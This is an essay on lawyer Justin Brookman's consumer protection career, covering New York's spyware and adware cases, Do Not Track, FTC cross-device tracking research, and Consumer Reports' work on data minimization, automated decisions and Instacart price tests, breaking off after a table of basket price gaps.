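# Justin Brookman: a career in consumer protection, from the New York Attorney General's office to AI policy at Consumer Reports

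## Internet cases at the New York Attorney General's office, 2004 to 2010

Justin Brookman is an American lawyer who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and lobbies on behalf of consumers. He has worked on consumer protection online for more than twenty years, first bringing internet cases for New York State, then as a privacy advocate, then at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, and since 2017 as an advocate again. Artificial intelligence came into his work through subjects he already covered: privacy, automated decisions about people, and fraud. His career so far:

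- 1998: law degree, New York University, after a bachelor's degree from the University of Virginia in 1995
- 1998 to 2004: litigation associate at the law firm Fried Frank, in New York and Washington
- 2004 to 2007: Assistant Attorney General in the Internet Bureau of the New York Attorney General's office
- 2007 to 2009: Chief of the Internet Bureau
- 2010 to 2015: Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, where he became Director of Consumer Privacy
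- 2015 to 2017: Policy Director of the FTC's Office of Technology Research and Investigation
- 2017 to the present: Consumer Reports, at first as Director, Consumer Privacy and Technology Policy, for its advocacy arm, Consumers Union

Most of the job titles come from Consumer Reports' summary of his career when it hired him. A biography from his CDT years, on The Daily Beast's website, gives his six years at Fried Frank and his move to CDT in January 2010. Several of the other dates come from The Org's directory entry, *Justin Brookman*, which dates his arrival at the bureau to August 2004 and his promotion to chief to October 2007. The entry matches the biography where they overlap, but the promotion date has no second source.

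### How a state attorney general enforces consumer law

New York's attorney general is elected and serves as the state government's chief lawyer. Brookman worked in the office under Eliot Spitzer until the end of 2006, and then under Andrew Cuomo. The office's announcements often name only the attorney general, so it can be hard to tell which staff lawyer did what. The Internet Bureau took complaints from the public, mediated disputes with online sellers and drafted legislation, according to *Internet Bureau*, by the New York Attorney General's Office.

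A case often starts with complaints. Staff investigate, sometimes with subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony), and then the office negotiates or sues. A settlement may be an "assurance of discontinuance," in which the company promises to stop, and often pays, without a trial. To sue, the office can file a complaint, which opens an ordinary lawsuit, or a petition, which opens a faster "special proceeding" that a judge may decide from the written filings alone. The office still uses all three. Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026) links to a complaint against MoneyLion, a petition against DailyPay and an assurance from Equifax, all from 2025.

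Two ideas do most of the work in this area of law. A deceptive practice misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. Leaving out an important fact can be enough, as when a company offers a free screensaver and keeps quiet about the advertising program that comes with it. An unfair practice need not mislead anyone. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal statute, a practice is unfair if it meets all three parts of a test:

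1. It causes substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

A program that slows millions of computers and reinstalls itself after the owner deletes it would be a reasonable candidate, regardless of what the fine print disclosed.

In the 2000s, New York's lawyers had no general ban on unfair practices to enforce. Section 349 of the state's General Business Law covered deceptive acts, Section 350 covered false advertising, and Executive Law Section 63(12) let the attorney general go to court over repeated fraud or illegality. If a company could show that it had disclosed what it was doing, the state would have difficulty proving deception, its main theory.

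### Intermix Media

On April 28, 2005, Spitzer sued Intermix Media, a Los Angeles company with more than 40 websites that offered free games, cursors and screensavers. The case concerned adware and spyware, which show advertisements or monitor users and are often installed without real consent. Brookman handled the suit under Kenneth Dreifach, then the bureau's chief, according to Government Technology's *NY Attorney General Sues Spyware Distributor*. One Intermix program, KeenValue, produced pop-up ads, and another, IncrediFind, redirected web addresses to the company's search engine. The state alleged that the programs were stored in unlikely places on the computer, could not be removed with the normal "Add/Remove" function and in some cases came back after deletion.

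Brookman described the investigators' method to the Los Angeles Times in *New York's Spitzer Sues Web Company Intermix* (2005). They recorded every program on a dedicated computer, downloaded something like a screensaver, and then recorded the programs again. Any other new program was software the user had not asked for. "This is not about advertising," Brookman said. "It's the new graffiti." The investigators estimated that Intermix had put 3.7 million such programs on New Yorkers' machines over about two years without adequate notice.

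New York had no spyware law, so the state relied on its old laws against deception and false advertising and on the common law of trespass. That may have been an advantage, because New York's Section 349 does not require proof of intent to deceive. California had a spyware law, but a spokesman for its attorney general told the Los Angeles Times that the attorney general thought it "virtually unenforceable", mainly because the state had to prove that intent.

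Intermix blamed its previous management for many of the practices, Gray reported in *New York Sues Internet Marketing Firm* (2005). The company soon agreed to pay $7.5 million over three years and to permanently stop distributing adware, redirect and toolbar programs. Intermix admitted no wrongdoing, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Its former chief executive, Brad Greenspan, agreed to pay another $750,000, according to Insurance Journal.

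The biography in The Daily Beast credits Brookman with "the first regulatory actions against spyware and adware companies". That is too strong for the country as a whole, because Law Journal Newsletters' *First Suit Filed Against Internet 'Spyware'* (2004) reported in November 2004 that the federal government had sued a New Hampshire man over spyware. The Los Angeles Times called the Intermix case the first such effort by a state, which fits the record.

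### Direct Revenue

On April 4, 2006, Spitzer also sued Direct Revenue, another adware company. Its chief executive had welcomed the Intermix suit as a chance to "draw a bright line" between spyware firms and companies he saw as legitimate, including his own. Benjamin Edelman's summary of the case papers, *People of the State of New York v. Direct Revenue, LLC*, includes the remark. Edelman, a spyware researcher, is hardly a neutral source, since he had published criticism of the company and its staff complained about him in their e-mails.

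Direct Revenue gave away games and screensavers, and each download also installed an "advertising client", a program that produced pop-up ads matched to the user's browsing. Other firms did much of the distribution, bundling the client with their own free software and often hiring subdistributors. Their bundles left a small "stub" file on the computer, which contacted Direct Revenue's servers, and the servers helped install the advertising software.

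Court records list Brookman as the state's lawyer in this case. He also wrote the long affirmation, a lawyer's formal statement of facts, that set out the evidence, with 135 numbered exhibits. Many are internal e-mails, and they are pretty damning. In Edelman's summary, one employee voted to offer no way of uninstalling the software "until such time as doing so is required by law". Another wrote that "we are MUCH less profitable with an add/remove function in place". The company reported revenue of $39 million for 2004.

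Between November 2004 and March 2006 investigators ran 29 tests of websites that distributed the software. (Insurance Journal gives a figure of 21 websites, which seems to count something different.) The results appear in the court's ruling, by Cahn (2008), in *People v Direct Revenue, LLC*:

| | Direct Revenue's own sites and ads | Other distributors |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 7 | 22 |
| Software installed | 6 | 21 |
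| Installed without the tester's consent | 0 | 12 |

In all seven direct tests, the investigator saw a link to the license agreement and a box with "Yes" and "No" buttons. The one investigator who clicked "No" got no software. Sixteen installations through the distributors came with no link to the agreement.

Direct Revenue called the suit a "baseless attempt" to "rewrite the rules of the adware business", Miller (2006) reported in *Spitzer Files Spyware Suit*. It argued that the state was attacking practices the industry had already dropped. This argument had some basis, since the company had hired a new chief executive and ended third-party distribution the year before, according to ClickZ's *NY Sues Direct Revenue for Alleged Spyware Practices*. But the company's lawyer also insisted that the old practices had been legal.

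Eric Goldman, David Post and Scott Christie had a different concern. They filed a friend-of-the-court brief that took no position on Direct Revenue's conduct. Goldman explained in *New York v. Direct Revenue Amicus Brief* that the state was arguing that disclosing certain facts only in a license agreement deceives people, and that click-through agreements were everywhere on the internet. The three thought an expedited proceeding was the wrong place to settle whether such disclosure was deceptive.

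On March 12, 2008, Justice Herman Cahn dismissed the whole case. His reasons went through the state's evidence group by group.

For the direct installations, the judge held that clicking "Yes" made a binding contract, even if people hadn't read the agreement, so long as they had the chance to read it and a clear way to refuse. The agreement disclosed the pop-up ads, and the state had not identified anything false in it. He also rejected the claims of trespass and computer tampering because users had consented.

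Cahn found that Direct Revenue was not liable for the other distributors' installations, though he did not find that those installations were honest. The state had conceded that the distributors were independent contractors, and their contracts required them to get consumers' consent. Knowing in general that some distributors misbehaved did not make the company liable, even if it profited.

The state had also asked for $500 for each of an alleged 150 million installations worldwide, which would come to $75 billion. The judge wanted to know which installations were deceptive and which had happened in New York, but the state had not said. It had identified no affected New Yorkers apart from its own investigators. In the Intermix case, the office had at least estimated a number for New York.

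Lastly, the state wanted the company's profits. Cahn replied that the statutes allowed restitution to consumers, but these consumers had paid nothing, since all the money had come from advertisers.

The opinion is fairly ordinary on the law of contracts and contractors, and the state's failure to tie the installations to New York looks like a real mistake. The result is still uncomfortable, because the software arrived without consent in more than half of the successful third-party tests and Direct Revenue owed nothing for it. The FTC, which pursued the company separately, did better through a settlement. According to the FTC, Direct Revenue gave up $1.5 million and had to monitor its affiliates and offer a working way to uninstall its software.

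### The advertisers who paid for it

By the time of the ruling, the office had already gone after the source of the money. On January 29, 2007, Cuomo announced settlements with the travel sites Priceline and Travelocity and the phone company Cingular Wireless, a date that Olshan's *NY AG Settlement Hold Online Advertisers Responsible for Displaying Ads* gives. All three had advertised through Direct Revenue. MediaPost's *Priceline, Travelocity, Cingular Fined For Adware* reported the state's findings on what they spent:

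| Advertiser | Paid to Direct Revenue, at least | Ads shown, at least | Paid to New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priceline | $481,765 | 6.1 million (four months only) | $35,000 |
| Travelocity | $767,955 | 2.1 million | $30,000 |
| Cingular | $592,172 | 27.6 million | $35,000 |

The settlements mattered more for their legal theory than for the sums paid. Under that theory, an advertiser shares responsibility when its ads reach people through software installed without full notice and consent, even if it bought the ads through a middleman. In a suit against the maker of harmful software, the state has to show that the maker, or someone it answers for, misled people, but Priceline had not installed any software or written a license agreement. Cuomo said advertisers could no longer escape liability by "turning a blind eye", according to Government Technology's *Settlements Hold Online Advertisers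 Responsible for Deceptively Installed Adware*.

The settlements required each advertiser to investigate how its ads were being delivered, both before hiring an adware company and every three months afterwards, and to stop using any program that broke the rules. The adware had to have a clear name, get consent and be practical to remove. Consumers whose software had been installed earlier without their consent had to be asked before they saw more ads.

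The economic case for this is strong because adware firms could change names and distributors, but they all needed advertisers, and household brands have reputations to protect. FTC commissioner Jon Leibowitz praised the settlements for this reason in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, written in the FTC's own Direct Revenue case. He wrote that advertising money gave such companies the incentive to expand "with or without consumers' consent".

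The legal case is weaker. The three companies settled instead of facing lawsuits and did not admit that the findings were accurate, so no judge tested the theory against them. A year later, Cahn would not hold even Direct Revenue responsible for its distributors. The advertisers were one step further removed, so they might well have won. But fighting would probably have cost more than $35,000, and the publicity would have been awful.

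Brookman's biography in The Daily Beast lists the actions against advertisers among his firsts. Coverage of the settlements does not name a staff lawyer, but they grew out of the Direct Revenue investigation, in which he was the state's counsel. The actions raised the question of how far responsibility extends beyond the person who deceives, which came up again much later with companies that sell AI voice-cloning tools.

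### Financial data, net neutrality and fake reviews

Other claims in the biography are harder to match to cases, including that Brookman brought the first action to enforce the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act's limits on the use of personal information collected by financial institutions. The likely match is a settlement with USSearch.com, an online data broker, which Olshan's *NY AG Non Public Information* dates to May 20, 2008. The company had obtained data from credit bureaus more than 2,385 times by falsely claiming a lawful purpose, and sold it to business clients. It paid $250,000, about five times what it had made from the sales, according to Government Technology's *New York AG Stops Internet Company from Illegally Selling Personal Information*. That article cites the Act but does not name a staff lawyer or describe the case as the first of its kind.

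Brookman did not handle all of the bureau's privacy cases. His colleague Karen Geduldig handled its suit against Gratis, a company accused of selling its users' records, according to InternetNews' *N.Y. AG Takes on Privacy Fight With Gratis*.

The best candidate for Brookman's work on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not discriminate between kinds of traffic, is an inquiry into Comcast, a cable company that was slowing down file-sharing traffic. GigaLaw's *N.Y. Attorney General Issues Subpoena to Comcast* reported in February 2008 that the office had requested information about the practice. BetaNews' *After FCC hearing turns into circus act, NY subpoenas Comcast records* dates the request to the day after a federal hearing on the subject. Neither article mentions Brookman, and a subpoena is only a demand for records, so the match is a guess. The free-speech cases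 remain unidentified, since the biography and Consumer Reports both mention them without naming a defendant.

In July 2009 Lifestyle Lift, a cosmetic surgery company, agreed to pay New York $300,000 because its employees had posed online as happy patients. This is "astroturfing", the faking of grassroots enthusiasm. The marketing blog Understanding Google My Business & Local Search, in *Plastic Surgery Co. Settles with NYS over False Reviews*, reproduced parts of the state's announcement, including internal e-mails in which staff were told to spend a slow Friday "doing more postings on the web as a satisfied client" and an employee was told to "Put your wig and skirt on". The company also built whole websites, such as MyFaceliftStory.com, and wrote the "user comments" itself or edited other people's to suit its purposes.

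Legally, this case was much simpler than the adware cases. The company's own employees told the lies, so it could not blame a distributor, and no reader had consented by clicking "Yes." The settlement barred employees from posing as consumers and required the company to disclose when it was behind promotional content.

The biography calls this the first case against a company for astroturfing. The state's announcement said only that it was "believed to be" the first in the nation, and ABC News' *Plastic Surgery Franchise Fined for Fake Internet Reviews* (2009) used the word "reportedly". Neither account of the settlement names Brookman, though by The Org's dates he was running the bureau at the time. He left that December.

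## Privacy advocacy at CDT and research at the FTC, 2010 to 2017

In January 2010 Brookman moved to CDT, which campaigns for an open internet and for its users' rights. He started as a senior fellow and became Director of Consumer Privacy that November, according to The Org. He no longer had subpoena power, but CDT could testify, publish, negotiate with companies and ask regulators to act. Under his direction it filed complaints with the FTC against companies over privacy and free expression, according to his biography at the Family Online Safety Institute, and he ran a working group where advocates and companies discussed privacy practices. He also led CDT's work on Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks websites and advertising firms not to follow a user across the web.

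### How the Do Not Track signal works

Most web pages pull in material from other companies, such as advertising networks. When a browser requests an ad, it normally sends the network the address of the page the user is on. The network can also store a cookie, a small file with a unique ID, on the user's computer. When the same browser requests an ad on another site, the network recognizes the ID. Over time, the network builds a log of the person's browsing, which it can use to choose ads.

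CDT and other groups asked the FTC in 2007 for a list of tracking companies that browsers could block, modeled on the Do Not Call list for telemarketing. Nothing came of it at first. Brookman told the story in his *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2013) to the Senate Commerce Committee. In 2009 two researchers, Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm, built a simpler version, and in 2010 Jon Leibowitz, who had praised New York's adware settlements and by then chaired the FTC, revived the idea. The major browsers soon offered the simpler version, which works like this:

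1. The user turns on a setting in the browser.
2. The browser adds a short signal, "DNT:1", to every request it sends, including requests to the ad networks on a page.
3. Each company that receives the signal decides what to do about it.

The weakness is in step three. The signal blocks nothing, and in his article *Protecting Privacy in an Era of Weakening Regulation* (2015) Brookman called it "probably not legally binding" in the United States. A company could ignore the signal unless it had promised to honor it, in which case ignoring it would be a deceptive practice. Even a willing company needed to know what "not tracking" meant, including whether it could still count how often it had shown someone an ad or keep logs to catch fraud.

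The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, took on that problem. In November 2011 it published two drafts, one on the signal and one on how to comply with it, and hoped to finish by mid-2012, as McCaney (2011) reported in *Universal Opt Out Option for Web Tracking Drafted*. Brookman edited the compliance document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (W3C, 2012), with a CDT colleague and two Google employees.

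The final text, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), sets different rules for the site a user means to visit and for the other companies on its pages. A newspaper may record what its readers do on its own site and tailor its pages to them, but it may not pass the data to companies that couldn't have collected it themselves. An ad network that receives DNT:1 may not link a person's activity across unrelated sites. It can still collect data if the user consents, if the data is permanently de-identified, or for four operational purposes: limiting how often a person sees an ad, billing and auditing, security, and fixing errors. The company may keep only the data reasonably necessary for those purposes and must publish how long it keeps it, an early form of data minimization.

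### The dispute with advertisers

Agreement on those rules took years. In April 2013 Brookman told the committee that the group had "effectively stalled" for well over a year on five issues:

| Issue | Stricter position | Looser position |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies and other unique IDs | Ban them for users who send the signal | Allow them for limited purposes, such as preventing fraud |
| Market research and product improvement | Not a reason to collect data | Allow it, with individual records kept for 53 weeks or longer |
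| Data stripped of identity | Company reasonably believes nobody can re-identify it, and promises not to try | Company may keep the technical ability, with internal rules against using it |
| Signals from browsers that may not reflect a user's choice | Honor any correctly formed signal | Let companies reject them |
| Keeping data for financial audits | Long retention is unnecessary | Up to seven years |

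Most of these are about whether Do Not Track should limit the collection of data or only its use to target ads. The industry already offered an opt-out through the Digital Advertising Alliance, an umbrella group of advertising trade associations. Brookman complained that it covered only the alliance's members, usually disappeared when users deleted their cookies, and stopped the targeted ads but not the tracking.

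Luigi Mastria, the alliance's managing director, disagreed at the same hearing. In *Testimony of Luigi Mastria* (2013), he described the opt-out as a way to "stop the collection and use of web viewing data". But he said companies could still collect such data for purposes including market research and product development. Those purposes could justify keeping almost anyone's browsing history, so Brookman seems to have been right on this point.

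Mastria's argument about browsers was stronger. At a White House event in February 2012, the alliance had promised to honor signals that users chose to send after reading an explanation of their effect. Microsoft then released Internet Explorer 10 with the signal on by default. A default setting is weak evidence of what a user wants, and the W3C group broadly agreed that the signal should reflect the user's choice. Still, this was no reason to ignore people who had turned it on themselves. Brookman pointed out that the alliance could have told its members to treat the signal as an opt-out, as Yahoo already did for other browsers.

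Mastria also warned that limits on data would hurt small publishers who offer free content. He cited research by Catherine Tucker, an MIT professor, which associated European privacy rules with a 65 percent drop in advertising performance. That figure was based on how many people expressed interest in buying a product, so it doesn't show how many websites would close. Brookman replied that Apple's Safari had blocked third-party cookies for years and its users still had plenty of free content. This isn't decisive either, because sites could absorb the loss on one browser while targeting everyone else.

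CDT had offered the W3C group a compromise in April 2012. Under it, companies could use unique IDs for narrow operational purposes but not for market research, and they could reject some signals as long as they immediately told the browser. Brookman said the proposal had gained no "significant traction", but the final text was close to it on all three points.

Brookman edited the W3C group's Do Not Track compliance document until September 2013 and also served as a co-chair of the group. As co-chair, he called one later step "a big deal", according to ANA's *Web Standards Group Moves Forward With Do-Not-Track Effort*, though the group still hadn't agreed on what data companies could collect. In 2015 he wrote that only a handful of companies, such as Twitter and Pinterest, responded to the signal. He argued that advertisers negotiated while they feared a new law and lost interest when the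 threat faded. There was a precedent for this in an industry code promised during an FTC investigation around 2000, which ended up with two companies following it. In January 2019 W3C published the compliance document only as a note and closed the group, citing insufficient adoption. State laws later made opt-out signals binding.

### Location data and data security

Brookman was asking Congress for binding rules well before Do Not Track failed. On May 10, 2011, he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about smartphones, which were harder for users to control than browsers because a phone's built-in ID was permanent, while cookies could be deleted. His *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2011) cites a Wall Street Journal test of 101 popular apps, 47 of which transmitted the phone's location.

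The Telecommunications Act of 1996 restricted what phone carriers could do with a customer's location, because at the time carriers were usually the only ones who knew it. By 2011 a phone could work out its location from nearby Wi-Fi networks, and an app could pass that on. People using these apps probably had no legal protection for their location data.

Even more oddly, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 seemed to protect a user's location more when she shared it on purpose than when an app took it in the background. If she sent an app her location to find a bar, the Act arguably restricted the app from sharing it, because the location was the content of a message, but if the app took her location in the background to sell advertising, the Act probably didn't apply.

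Brookman asked for a general privacy law requiring opt-in consent for precise location and other sensitive data, and for a rule that the government needs a warrant to get location records. He opposed stretching the federal anti-hacking law to cover app makers, many of whom were amateurs or small startups, because he thought prison was too harsh a penalty. Senator Al Franken, who chaired the hearing, introduced a bill to require consent for location data. The Judiciary Committee passed it in December 2012, but it went no further.

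U.S. House of Representatives records also list a prepared statement by Brookman for what was apparently a hearing on data theft on May 4, 2011. His 2015 article discusses data security at more length. Since 2005 the FTC had treated poor security as an unfair practice, reasoning that it exposes people's information, customers can't detect it, and fixing it costs far less than the damage it causes. Congress was more interested in a national rule requiring businesses to notify people after a breach, as 47 states already did. Brookman objected that the bills were weaker than the laws in states like California and would preempt, or override, state laws. Businesses found notification a hassle, but he called this "a feature of these laws, not a bug", because it gave them a reason to protect the data.

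### Is collection itself a harm?

Stolen data is an obvious injury. It is harder to say what someone loses when an ad network merely records which websites they read. This mattered legally, because the FTC's unfairness test requires substantial injury and courts were throwing out privacy suits whose plaintiffs couldn't show one. Brookman and Hans (2013), in *Why Collection Matters*, argued that people have a legitimate interest in the collection itself, whatever the company means to do with the data. They listed five threats:

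- Data breach: a larger database is a more attractive target and does more damage when it leaks.
- Misuse by employees: an engineer at Google had spied on teenagers' chats and call logs.
- Unwanted later uses: a company can change its mind, or sell data to brokers who use it to deny people credit or jobs.
- Government access: agencies get much of their data from companies, often without having to show suspicion of a particular person.
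- Chilling effects: people who feel watched may be less willing to try out unpopular ideas.

Data that a company never collects can't be put to unwanted uses later, stolen by hackers or obtained through a court order. A company's internal rules can fully solve only the first of these problems, and even then a new owner might drop them. A privacy policy doesn't stop hackers, and a company has to obey a court order regardless of what it promised its customers.

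I think that last step is strong, but the paper's subtitle, which calls surveillance "a de facto privacy harm", goes a bit far.

Four of the five threats concern what someone might do with the data later, which makes collection a risk more than an injury. Only chilling effects come from being watched. To support that threat, Brookman and Hans relied on the theory of the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is looking, rather than on measurements of behavior. They called their ambition "deliberately modest" and did not claim that the privacy interest always outweighs commercial ones or that all collection needs express consent.

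The opposing view is that the law should leave collection alone and regulate harmful uses. Brookman describes it critically in his 2015 article and traces it to a 2013 World Economic Forum paper, the scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and a 2014 report by President Obama's science advisers. Its supporters argue that limits on collection would sacrifice the enormous social benefits of large data sets. They also argue that consent has become a formality, because companies can put anything into terms that nobody reads. The science advisers added that policy shouldn't rely on deleting data or removing names, because people can sometimes reverse either step.

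His opponents' point about consent is hard to answer, and Brookman himself cites evidence for it, an estimate that reading the privacy policies of the sites a person visits would take about 201 hours a year. He thought this called for clearer notices and real control, while his opponents concluded that control was hopeless. Their argument about deletion is much weaker, since an imperfect safeguard can still prevent a lot of damage. A ban on harmful uses also does nothing about breaches, because data thieves would ignore it.

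Brookman didn't expect help from Congress soon, so he advised people to protect themselves with tools such as tracker blockers. He admitted that these tools were no substitute for a law. They also leave the work to consumers, most of whom, by his account, don't know how companies are tracking them.

### The FTC's research office and cross-device tracking

In August 2015 Brookman announced on Twitter that he was joining the FTC's new Office of Technology Research and Investigation as policy director, according to i360Gov's *Online Privacy Advocate Joins New FTC Office*. The office provided the FTC with staff who could test technology and publish their findings. Its subjects included smartphone security, internet-connected household devices and cross-device tracking, which combines a person's activity on phones, computers and other devices into one profile.

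Companies can link devices in two ways. "Deterministic" tracking relies on something the user provides, such as an email address used to log in on both a phone and a laptop. A site can pass the address to a tracking company as a "hash", a scrambled code that is always the same for a given address, so the company can match the two devices without seeing the address. "Probabilistic" tracking is an educated guess. If a phone shares an internet connection with one computer during office hours and with another at night, all three probably belong to the same person.

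Brookman, Rouge and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-Device Tracking*, tested how much of this an ordinary user could detect. They took the 20 most popular websites in each of five categories: games, sports, news, shopping and reference. They then set up two virtual computers on the same local network, to look like two devices in one home, and invented a person who owned both. Each computer visited the 100 sites twice. On the first visit the researchers logged in wherever they could, using the same details on both machines, and on the second they browsed without deliberately logging in. Software recorded every outside company the browsers contacted and what they sent. The main results were:

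- 861 outside domains received connections from both computers. (One company can own several domains.)
- On average, 34 of the 100 sites connected to at least one of two leading firms that specialize in probabilistic tracking.
- 16 sites shared an email address or username, or a hash of one, with a total of 60 outside domains.
- 106 outside domains had their cookie IDs passed to other outside domains, which could let companies combine their lists of linked devices.

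The team also read the sites' privacy policies. Only three explicitly discussed letting other companies track people across devices. Half of the policies didn't mention Do Not Track, 22 said the site ignored it, and 26 said the industry was still working out the standard. Just two sites said they changed their behavior in response to Do Not Track, and one of them, Wiktionary, treated every visitor as having asked not to be tracked. AdExchanger's *Full Disclosure* reports that Brookman first presented the findings at an FTC workshop in November 2015.

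The study found a widespread capacity to track people across devices, but it couldn't establish how often companies did so, because they match devices on their own servers, where users can't see it. Ordinary advertising also collects the data needed for probabilistic matching, and a site might share a hashed email address only to look up a customer's demographics. The researchers may also have undercounted data sharing, because they could recognize only common types of hash and couldn't see companies exchanging data directly. They did not test phone apps or smart TVs, and a coding error lost the data from two sites.

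This is a problem for the idea of regulating only how companies use data. If trained researchers can't tell from outside what a company does with data, consumers can't either, and a regulator has to know which company to investigate before it can demand records. Brookman and his colleagues did not draw that conclusion. They declined to weigh the benefits of cross-device tracking against the risks, and noted that their views were not necessarily the FTC's.

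Brookman also helped start and investigate enforcement cases against online data brokers and digital tracking companies, according to his Information Technology and Innovation Foundation biography, which does not name the companies. He left the FTC in August 2017.

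## Privacy law, automated decisions and pricing at Consumer Reports, 2017 to 2026

When Brookman joined Consumers Union in 2017, one of his tasks, according to Consumer Reports, was to spread the use of the Digital Standard, a set of criteria for evaluating products' privacy and security. Consumer Reports had launched the standard that March, several months before he left the FTC.

Consumer Reports rates thousands of products a year, and the Digital Standard extends that work to how products handle their owners' data. A bad rating can give a manufacturer a reason to improve even where no law requires it. Test results are also useful in lobbying, and Brookman's job included using the organization's research to find gaps in the law. But ratings only help with things people choose to buy, and consumers don't choose data brokers, so a bad review would do a broker little harm.

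Brookman's job has also covered what happens to devices after people buy them. When he was hired, he said consumers should keep "traditional ownership and control" over smart devices. Consumer Reports' *Latest from Justin Brookman* includes a September 2025 call for Microsoft to keep supporting Windows 10 and a February 2026 statement backing a federal right-to-repair bill.

Consumer Reports' staff page gives his current title as Director, Technology Policy. He signed one December 2025 letter as "Director, Digital Marketplace Policy", but an April 2026 statement uses the technology title again.

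### Data minimization

Brookman's main proposal for privacy law is data minimization, a rule that companies may collect, use, share and keep only the data reasonably necessary to provide what the consumer asked for. The usual alternatives rely on consent. Under an opt-out law, a company can use the data until the consumer objects, and under an opt-in law it has to ask first.

When someone orders groceries through an app, the company needs the order, a delivery address and a payment, and all three rules let it use them. The company may also want to sell the customer's purchase history to a data broker, who might work out from it that she is pregnant or has diabetes.

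| Rule | If the customer does nothing | What she has to do to prevent the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | The company can sell her history | Find the right setting, in this app and every other one |
| Opt-in | The company can't sell it, but can keep asking | Refuse whenever it asks |
| Data minimization | The company can't sell it | Nothing |

In his May 2025 Senate testimony, Brookman said that minimization protects data "by default", while the alternatives mean "relentless requests" for consent or "innumerable" opt-outs. In 2015, he had wanted clearer notices and real control. He now more or less agreed with his old opponents that consent was a formality, but concluded that the law should restrict the data itself.

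He described three attempts to get the rule adopted:

- In February 2021 Consumer Reports published a model state privacy law based on data minimization.
- In January 2022 it published a paper with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy nonprofit, on how the FTC could impose the rule without a new law, by declaring excessive data practices unfair.
- In September 2024 the two groups published a compromise bill that started from Connecticut's privacy law, which several other states had used as a model.

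Acting through the FTC depends on meeting the three-part unfairness test. It is easy to show that consumers can't reasonably avoid a sale they don't know about. Substantial injury is harder to show, for the same reason it was when Brookman argued at CDT that collection itself was a problem. Going back to state legislatures with the 2024 bill avoided this difficulty. Twenty states had passed general privacy laws by then, but Brookman thought most were too weak to do much about data brokers.

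The advertising industry had already argued, during the Do Not Track dispute, that limits on data would hurt free services. This objection has some force against data minimization, because targeted advertising may pay for a free app even though nobody asks the app for it. The best reply is that the app could still sell ads based on what is on the screen, though these may well earn less.

More recently, business groups have focused on the number of privacy laws. The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet have repeatedly asked Congress for one national standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. House Republicans proposed one, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* (2026) defended the bill by arguing that state laws impose inconsistent duties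 on companies and protect consumers unevenly.

Brookman opposed the bill in a Consumer Reports statement, calling it "a weak federal framework riddled with loopholes" that would displace better protections in some states and cities. Complying with twenty laws is costly, especially for a small company, but a strict national rule would be just as uniform as a lax one. The demand for uniformity is therefore not a reason to reject data minimization.

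### How AI entered the work

In November 2024 Brookman told the Senate that he had been head of technology policy for seven years and that "during all that time we have been active on AI policy". His written testimony cites these documents, among others:

| Date | Document | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Comments on consumer privacy for FTC hearings | Katie McInnis |
| October 2022 | Paper on legal barriers to auditing algorithms | Nandita Sampath |
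| November 2022 | Comments on FTC privacy and security rules | Brookman and others |
| March 2023 | Comments to California's privacy agency on security audits, risk assessments and automated decisions | Matt Schwartz and Brookman |
| May 2024 | Statement backing Colorado's AI bill | Grace Gedye |

This record supports a weaker claim than his, that his team worked on privacy throughout and AI gradually became a larger part of its work. The earliest document dates from more than a year after he arrived, and its title is about privacy. The first with algorithms in its title came in October 2022, about five years into the job. There may have been earlier AI work, since the footnotes may be incomplete and comments on privacy can also deal with automated decisions. His colleagues wrote much of the material.

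Sampath's paper dealt with outsiders' inability to see what a company's software does with data, a problem Brookman knew from the FTC's cross-device study. It called for changing laws that get in the way of good-faith testing. It also recommended protections for whistleblowers, since employees can see things that no outside test would reveal.

Automated decision-making is the use of software, including AI, to make or shape decisions about people. An employer might use it to rank job applicants, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved or why it ranked her low. Consumer Reports wanted developers to explain how such systems work and to account for potential bias. In his 2025 testimony, Brookman worried that people rely too much on systems that aren't well designed for tasks like hiring or deciding who gets benefits.

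Colorado passed what he called the first comprehensive bill on bias in AI systems used for high-stakes decisions. It also requires companies to label AI systems that interact with consumers. Consumer Reports backed the bill in May 2024 but asked the legislature to strengthen it before it was due to take effect in 2026. Gedye then served on the state task force that was to recommend revisions.

### Instacart's price tests

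Brookman also warned the Senate in both testimonies that AI lets companies personalize prices and so take more of the value from each sale. A year after the first warning, Consumer Reports had evidence about Instacart, a large grocery delivery and pickup company. In 2022, Instacart had bought Eversight, whose AI software runs price experiments for retailers. Instacart wrote on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment".

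Consumer Reports tested this in September 2025 with Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organization. The method was simple:

1. Volunteers joined a video call (or, in one of the five tests, met in a conference room) and opened Instacart at the same time.
2. They all selected the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts.
3. They took screenshots of the prices, without buying anything, and most answered questions about themselves.

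In all, 437 people submitted data, but many of the files were incomplete or wrong, and the researchers used 193. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) reports that 74 percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. One Safeway in Washington had five prices for a dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79. The totals for whole baskets varied less:

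| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

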